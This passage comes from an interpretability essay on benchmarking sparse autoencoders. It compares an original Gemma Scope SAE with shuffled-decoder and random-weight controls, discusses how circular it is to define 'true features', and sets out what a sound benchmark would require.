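### Shuffling the directions of a real SAE

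Chanin also damaged a real SAE from Gemma Scope in two ways. One version shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired exactly as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept the L0 about the same. These are the scores on a reduced version of the tests:

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
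|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change when every decoder direction was wrong, because both tests use only the encoder. This also makes the frozen-decoder results less surprising, since the two tests measure only when a latent fires, and freezing its direction affects that only indirectly, through training.

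Raw scores can be misleading without a baseline, as the results for random weights show. Random latents reached an accuracy of 0.744, while guessing would give about 0.5, so their advantage over guessing was roughly two-thirds of the original SAE's. For automated interpretability, their score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "none".

SCR and TPP both passed this check, despite doing worst on the artificial data. Sparse probing did best on that data but failed half of the check. RAVEL has the best record on real models because its scores are repeatable, fall sharply when the decoder is wrong, and have separated similar SAEs. However, a Soft-Frozen SAE can match a fully trained one on RAVEL, and nobody has tested the benchmark on an SAE known to be perfect.

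### The circle

To check whether a benchmark finds true features, researchers need to know what the true features are, and in a language model they would need a trustworthy benchmark to find that out. Chanin avoids this problem by using data with planted features, but a true feature in that data is, by construction, a direction that contributes to a sum. The audit can therefore show that sparse probing tracks hidden directions where they exist, but not that a language model has any or that "true feature" should mean a hidden direction.

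Someone who thinks true features are units of computation has little reason to accept the MCC as the standard, because the artificial activations don't feed into later layers, so no planted feature has a function. The audit couldn't test RAVEL, the measure closest to that view, for the same reason. Someone who judges dictionaries by their usefulness could still defend SCR. If the goal is to remove a classifier's bias by switching off exactly ten latents, the best SAE is the one that does this best, even though the oracle has better directions.

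Repeatability and the ability to separate SAEs don't depend on any of these views, but a measure of the wrong thing could have both.

The audit's failures are less circular than its successes. Planted directions are the most favourable case for using a benchmark to find hidden directions, so a measure that ranks a perfect answer below flawed ones is unreliable for that purpose, whatever language models turn out to be like. A good result on planted directions applies to a language model only if the model's activations are similar enough to the artificial ones.

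### Whether agreement between tests could break the circle

Researchers might come to trust SAE tests without first having a perfect one, as happened with thermometers. If several tests that work in different ways all favoured the same latents, the agreement would be hard to explain unless the latents had something real in common.

Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence when the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents that match nothing in the model, and each test wrongly passes 10% of them. If the errors are independent, about 10 latents pass both tests. But if both tests tend to wrongly pass latents that fire on a single word, as many as 100 could pass both, in which case the second test would rule out none of the latents the first wrongly passed.

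The existing measures share many weaknesses. Sparse probing and automated interpretability both ignore the decoder, and SCR and TPP both remove latents and retest classifiers, partly on the same collection of biographies. Reconstruction and interpretability scores could both be high on random transformers because each token has a consistent vector. The average correlation of 0.44 between measures in Chanin's more varied set of SAEs comes from only four SAEs and may partly reflect these shared weaknesses.

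A better example is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz and Dantas, 2026), which studies vision models. It first matches latents to concepts that people have labelled in images. It then uses pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute to check that the matched latents change in the expected direction while others don't. The second step can catch errors that the first would miss. For example, a latent that responds to branches might match "red wing" because birds with red wings usually sit on branches, but it wouldn't respond differently if only the wing's colour changed. Because the test changes only the image, it can show that a latent responds to a concept but not that the model uses the latent.

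*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises another limit of agreement among tests: incompatible explanations may pass the same good test. The paper distinguishes two causes. Sometimes many explanations fit the data, and researchers can narrow them down by adding criteria such as simplicity. In other cases a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, and only more varied interventions can tell them apart. Agreement among tests can show that a dictionary is good, but researchers would also have to show that rival dictionaries fail before they could call it the right one.

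### What a benchmark would need in order to define true features

To give "true feature" a usable meaning, a benchmark would have to report every score next to the scores of more than one kind of random control. A model with random weights tests whether the latents depend on what the model learned. A shuffled decoder tests whether their directions matter, and a Soft-Frozen SAE tests whether full training was necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds others, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained model. Many of these controls take little compute. If an SAE were no better than 20 random versions, it would beat all of them with a probability of at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

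On data with planted features, an oracle that knows those features should get the highest score, and the range below it should be wide enough to separate good SAEs from excellent ones. This should hold for several kinds of data, including data with features that lie on curves, or the benchmark will favour designs suited to single directions. Scores from repeated tests should also differ by less than the improvements researchers want to measure. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets suggests that using more concepts helps.

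The benchmark would also need causal tests, to catch cases like the French latent that had no effect on the model. These tests should run the language model's own later layers, which SCR and TPP leave out. Because a flexible procedure can find a combination of latents that produces almost any chosen change, researchers should select the latents on one set of examples and then test whether editing them changes the model's behaviour on different ones.

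Finally, some concepts should be new to the SAE's designers, so that they can't score well just by tuning it for familiar ones such as professions and first letters. The organisers could choose the new concepts after everyone had submitted their SAEs. The concepts would still be human ones, though, and a model may not use them.

Even this benchmark wouldn't be neutral between the views, because the score's meaning would depend on how researchers built the oracle. If the oracle consisted of planted directions, a high score would mean that an SAE is good at finding hidden directions. To test whether an SAE finds units of computation, researchers would need a network whose weights they had set by hand, so that they knew which directions its later layers use. They could then include a direction that appears in the activations but that no later layer uses. A latent for that direction would count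 as correct on the first benchmark and as an error on the second.
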